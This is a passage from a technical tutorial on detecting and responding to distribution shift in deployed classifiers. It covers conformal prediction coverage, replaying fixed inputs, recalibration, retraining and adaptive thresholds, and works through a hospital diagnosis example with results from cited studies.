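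The correction makes the accuracy estimate less precise. Each audited report counts ten times, so April's weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even with 415 labels. Sequential tests also need wider confidence bounds, because a weighted loss can reach 10, whereas the original loss could not exceed 1. Auditing a fifth of the confident reports instead of a tenth would halve the range of the weighted loss and cut the standard error to about 1.7 points.

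## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a response

Different faults affect different measures, so a team can narrow down the cause of an alarm by comparing several monitors. In this table, "scores" are the softmax scores of live cases, and "coverage" is measured at the threshold in use.

| Accuracy | Scores | Calibration | Coverage | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Moved | Intact | On target | A new mix of cases that the model handles well, or scores that separate easy cases from hard ones differently | Set size, and the share of cases on each side of any cut-off |
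| Flat | Moved | Worse | Below target | A new temperature, number format or model version behind an old threshold | Replay of fixed inputs |
| Flat | Moved | Roughly intact | Below target | More cases with labels that the sets often omit | Coverage for each true label |
| Flat | Unmoved | Intact | Below target | Different true labels among the cases the model gets wrong | Log loss, and errors by true label |
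| Falling | Unmoved | Worse | Usually below target | Same inputs but different true labels, or an unrepresentative labelled sample | Labels for a random sample, and any new definition of a diagnosis |
| Falling | Moved | Worse | Usually below target | Inputs that have lost information, or new kinds of case | Missing fields, new equipment, and a replay |
| Flat or falling | Moved | Worse | On target | A threshold that adjusts itself | Coverage and set size at a fixed threshold |

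The pattern in which accuracy and scores stay the same is easy to miss. In the three-label example at T = 1, suppose B and C swap frequencies, so that 9% of cases are B and 24.5% are C, while the inputs look the same. The model still answers A with a confidence of 0.665 and is still right 66.5% of the time. But its prediction sets contain only A and B, so coverage falls from 0.910 to 0.755. Log loss rises from 0.83 to 0.99.

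### Replaying fixed inputs

The hospital can check whether the model or the data has changed by running its frozen test cases through the live service and comparing the scores with those it saved at launch. It doesn't need labels for this comparison. If the scores differ by more than they would between two runs of an unchanged system, the model or the software around it has changed. If they match, the cause lies in the patients, their records or their diagnoses.

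The frozen cases have to enter the system at the same point as real ones. Suppose a software update stops laboratory results from reaching the model. If the hospital saved the frozen cases after the step that collects those results, replaying them will produce the same outputs as before, and the hospital will wrongly conclude that its patients have changed.

The model and the patients may both have changed. Suppose mean confidence rises from 0.79 in February to 0.91 in April. The hospital reruns April's reports with February's model settings and gets a mean of 0.81. The new patients then account for 0.02 of the rise and the new settings for 0.10.

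If the replay matches and labels are available, WATCH's input martingale and main martingale can together give a further clue. Prinster and colleagues interpret the alarms as follows:

- If only the input martingale signals, the inputs have changed mildly and reweighting has compensated.
- If both signal, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work.
- If only the main martingale signals, the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

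On medical spending data with artificial shifts, the averages over 200 runs followed these patterns. However, the engineer's change would also trigger only the main martingale, because the scores changed while the reports stayed the same. The hospital should do the replay first, because otherwise it may look for a new disease when the cause is a changed setting.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight supply-chain classification tasks before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points and barely correlated with the test results (0.19 at most). The loss correlated much more strongly (0.83) with how much each model relied on its most important input. In one exception,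 a single input had 43% of the total importance, but the model lost almost no coverage. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43) than for the boosted decision trees in the main analysis. With boosted trees, it makes sense to check the most important input first.

### Restoring the old settings or moving the threshold

If a replay shows that a setting has changed, the simplest response is to change it back. The old threshold then fits the scores again, provided the patients are still similar. The hospital needs no new labels, only a second replay to confirm that the scores match the saved ones. It should also go back over the reports it processed while the setting was different. If the share below the 0.8 cut-off fell from 60% to 35%, about 250 of every 1,000 reports skipped the second reader because of the change.

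If a team can't go back to the old version, because the provider has withdrawn it or the update fixed a security flaw, it can refit the conformal threshold. In the three-label example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raised B's nonconformity score to 0.883, just above the threshold of 0.85. Raising the threshold to 0.89 puts B back in the prediction set. Alternatively, the team can divide the sharpened logits by 2, which undoes the temperature change, as the last column shows.

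| | No response | Threshold moved to 0.89 | Logits divided by 2, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Prediction set | A | A, B | A, B |
| Coverage | 0.665 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.202 | +0.202 | 0 |
| Forecast of C per 1,000 cases (true number: 90) | 16 | 16 | 90 |

Moving the threshold fixes the sets but not the probabilities. At the hospital, the ward doctors would get useful lists again, but too many reports would still not go to the second reader, and the manager's forecasts would still be wrong.

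A team that plans to both correct the scores and refit the threshold should correct the scores first. Suppose the hospital raises its threshold from 0.87 to 0.97 to suit the sharpened scores, and an engineer later restores the temperature. The nonconformity scores for the report in the first table return to 0.39, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.97, so the list now shows all four diagnoses.

The labels needed for a refit depend on the cause of the alarm. If only the software changed, the old labelled cases still represent the patients, and the hospital can run them through the new software to get new scores. If the patients changed, the hospital needs newly confirmed diagnoses. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses an exact formula for how far a refit can miss its target by chance. With 100 labelled cases and a 10% target, the formula gives 98.75% confidence that the sets omit the true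 label less than 17.5% of the time. By the same formula, 1,000 cases lower that limit to about 12%.

The scores used to fit the threshold must come from the version that will be in service. Dubey and Huo tested this on a system that lists possible answers to exam questions, replacing its 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The lists omitted the right answer 8.9% of the time when the threshold was fitted to the new model's scores, the same rate as before the swap, and 15.4% of the time when it was fitted to the old model's scores on the same questions. The simulation drew repeatedly from a pool of 200 questions, and the effect was much smaller for another pair of models.

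If no labels are available, a team can calibrate with labels guessed from the model's own predictions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, found that this reduced the loss of coverage on three image datasets but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how much the inputs with each label have changed, so the method is a stopgap until real labels arrive.

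### Recalibrating the probabilities

When the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed a model that predicts whether a hospitalised COVID-19 patient will survive for 28 days. AUROC fell only from 0.772 in the first validation to 0.758 in later use, but calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed survival along a smooth calibration curve, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. They simulated several ways of updating the model over 25,677 later patients.

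| Update | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Intercept only | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| All coefficients of the existing predictors | 0.749 | 0.014 |

Adjusting the intercept removed most of the error, probably because survival had risen from 77.0% to 89.1%. If nothing else had changed, everyone's odds of survival would have been multiplied by 2.4, and a patient with a predicted 80% chance of survival would have had a 91% chance. Adjusting the intercept corrects exactly this kind of error. Using the model without updates gave a negative net benefit over a wide range of decision thresholds, while updating it made the net benefit generally positive.

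Levy and colleagues checked calibration after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000 whose outcomes were known, and updated the model when the error exceeded 0.03. They waited the full 28 days for each outcome, and they found that ignoring this delay made the results look too good. An intercept alone needs fewer labels. If the slope is fixed,

standard error of the intercept ≈ 1 / √(n × average of p(1 − p))

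For probabilities near 0.2, this is about 0.18 with 200 labelled cases and 0.11 with 500. So 500 cases are enough to correct an error of 0.4 but not one of 0.1.

For a classifier with several labels, a temperature replaces the slope, and a constant added to each label's logit replaces the intercept. A temperature can correct confidence that is too extreme or not extreme enough. Constants can correct for a change in how common each label is, but unlike a temperature, they can change the top label. Suppose pneumonia falls from 50% to 25% of patients and pulmonary embolism rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, while patients with each diagnosis look the same as before. For the report in the first table, at T = 1, the correction halves the weight of pneumonia and triples that of embolism. Embolism's score rises from 0.14 to 0.42, making it the top diagnosis. The hospital should therefore check accuracy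 again after adding constants.

### Retraining

A model that no longer distinguishes the labels needs retraining. Typical signs are a fall in accuracy that a fresh random sample confirms, or sets that stay too large after a refit.

Retraining needs far more labels than the other responses. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a five-label classifier on 10,000 artificial cases and then changed some of the data. With 200 new labels, they used half to retrain the model from scratch and half to set the threshold, and the retrained model's prediction sets averaged 3.8 of the five labels. With 5,000 new labels, the average was 1.7. The old model with a refitted threshold averaged about 1.2 labels throughout. Every method had coverage of about 90%, so the old model was still the better choice by these overall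 measures. In Lee's supply-chain tasks, retraining recovered 19 points of coverage, but this came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) mentions a statistical procedure for choosing between a small update and a full revision. The procedure sometimes selects a full revision even in small samples, so a shortage of labels doesn't always rule one out.

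New training labels can also reflect the old model's influence. If its alerts prevented some transfers to intensive care, a model retrained on those patients' records may stop raising the alerts that protected them. The hospital should record which patients had an alert and what treatment followed, and it should test any retrained model with the same replay it uses for other new versions.

### Recording the change and leaving the model alone

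Many alarms require no repair. Dubey and Huo switched a stream of mixed exam questions to a single subject and monitored how often the answer lists omitted the right answer. Their monitor raised an alarm only on strong evidence that this rate exceeded an agreed limit. It did so in all 210 runs where a separate audit had found the new subject harmful, and in none of the 192 where the audit had found the rate within the limit. In another test, they changed the scores without changing which prediction sets contained the true label. Their monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, while an ordinary conformal martingale did so in up to 96.9%.

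To leave the model alone, the hospital still needs enough labels to rule out a drop in coverage that would matter to the doctors. For example, it needs roughly 250 labels to rule out a fall from 90% to 85%. The hospital should also check that the second reader's workload is still manageable.

The record should include the date, what changed and the evidence that users were unaffected. If the hospital then adopts a new reference window to stop repeated alarms, it should keep the original too. Otherwise, a series of small changes could add up without triggering an alarm. Jenkins and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, quickly became outdated as survival improved, but its replacement came about 13 years after the original.

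### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A team can automate threshold refitting with adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The method replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate α(t) and updates it after each label:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set for case t omitted the true label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. The next threshold is the 1 − α(t + 1) quantile of the calibration scores. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which loosens the threshold, and a success raises the rate by 0.0005, which tightens it. Nine successes offset one miss, so the working rate is stable only when about one set in ten misses the true label.

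This holds however the data change. If α(t) falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. If α(t) exceeds 1, the method returns no labels, so it always misses and the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ × T)

Starting from α(1) = 0.1 with step size γ = 0.005, this guarantees coverage within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound, but too large a step can make coverage unstable, while too small a step adapts slowly (Jun and Ohn, 2026, *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*). The method also needs a steady supply of labels, which a hospital doesn't have if it waits weeks for a diagnosis.

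An adaptive threshold can hide the fault it compensates for. Suppose the three-label classifier uses adaptive conformal inference with its old calibration scores, and α(t) is 0.1 when the temperature drops to 0.5. The sets shrink to A alone and miss the true label 33.5% of the time, so α(t) falls by about 0.0012 per case. After about nine labelled cases, α(t) falls below 0.09 and the threshold jumps to 0.910, which puts B back in the sets. After that, coverage stays near 90% and the sets average 1.96 labels, compared with 2 before the change. Nobody would notice a problem from either number, although the model's confidence is still 20 points too high.

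Dubey and Huo found a similar effect with real scores from a language model. They compared a fixed threshold with an online conformal method, which also adjusts its threshold to maintain coverage. Each question had ten possible answers, and the target miss rate was 10%.

| Questions | Online threshold: misses, set size | Fixed threshold: misses, set size |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 10.1%, 8.84 | 12.6%, 8.63 |
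| Computer science only | 10.2%, 8.54 | 23.6%, 7.71 |
| Philosophy only | 10.7%, 8.89 | 48.6%, 5.65 |

On philosophy questions, the online method maintained coverage by returning about three more answers per question than the fixed threshold did. Someone who monitored only coverage would not know that these sets ruled out barely one answer in ten. In Lee's study, adaptive conformal inference also restored coverage under severe shifts but made the sets substantially less informative. The dashboard therefore has to show set size as well as coverage.

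But the size of the online method's sets would not have revealed the philosophy shift. They grew only from 8.84 to 8.89 answers, because they were already so large that they had little room to grow. With the fixed threshold, a team could have seen the sets shrink by three answers without any labels, and once labels arrived, it could have seen that the miss rate had nearly quadrupled. A service that uses an adaptive threshold should therefore also compute and monitor the sets that the old fixed threshold would have returned. This takes no extra labels or model runs.

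### Groups that an average conceals

A repair can restore overall coverage but still leave coverage too low for the patients who need it most. In their artificial data, Zhou and colleagues called a case hard if the old model's top label had at most a 50% chance of being right. The results below are for 2,000 labelled cases from the changed population and a 90% coverage target.

| Response | Overall coverage | Coverage of hard cases | Average set size | Set size for hard cases |
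|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the threshold | 90.0% | 46.5% | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Adjust the temperature, then refit | 90.0% | 45.5% | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Retrain, then refit | 90.1% | 69.7% | 2.26 | 2.71 |
| Add an audit model, then refit | 90.2% | 86.8% | 1.75 | 4.00 |

The refitted threshold met its target because it covered 99.4% of the easy cases, but more than half of the hard cases got a set that left out the true label. More labels did not help, since coverage of the hard cases was still only 46.1% with 5,000 labels. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern on tissue images when 10% of the images came from a hospital that was not in the training data.

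An audit model is a second classifier that predicts whether the first one's top label is right. Zhou and colleagues train it on half of the new labelled cases, using the original inputs and signals such as confidence, entropy and distance from the training data. They use its estimate as the top label's probability, divide the remaining probability among the other labels, and refit the threshold on the other half of the cases. With only 200 labels, this method covered 66.8% of the hard cases, so it also needs more labels than that.

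To cover the hard cases, the lists had to include an average of four of the five labels. A ward doctor would learn little from such a list, so it may be more useful to send these reports to the second reader. The hospital can also break coverage down by groups it already knows, such as diagnosis, ward or age. To set a usable threshold for each group at a 90% target, it needs at least nine labelled cases per group, and several hundred for coverage to be reliable.
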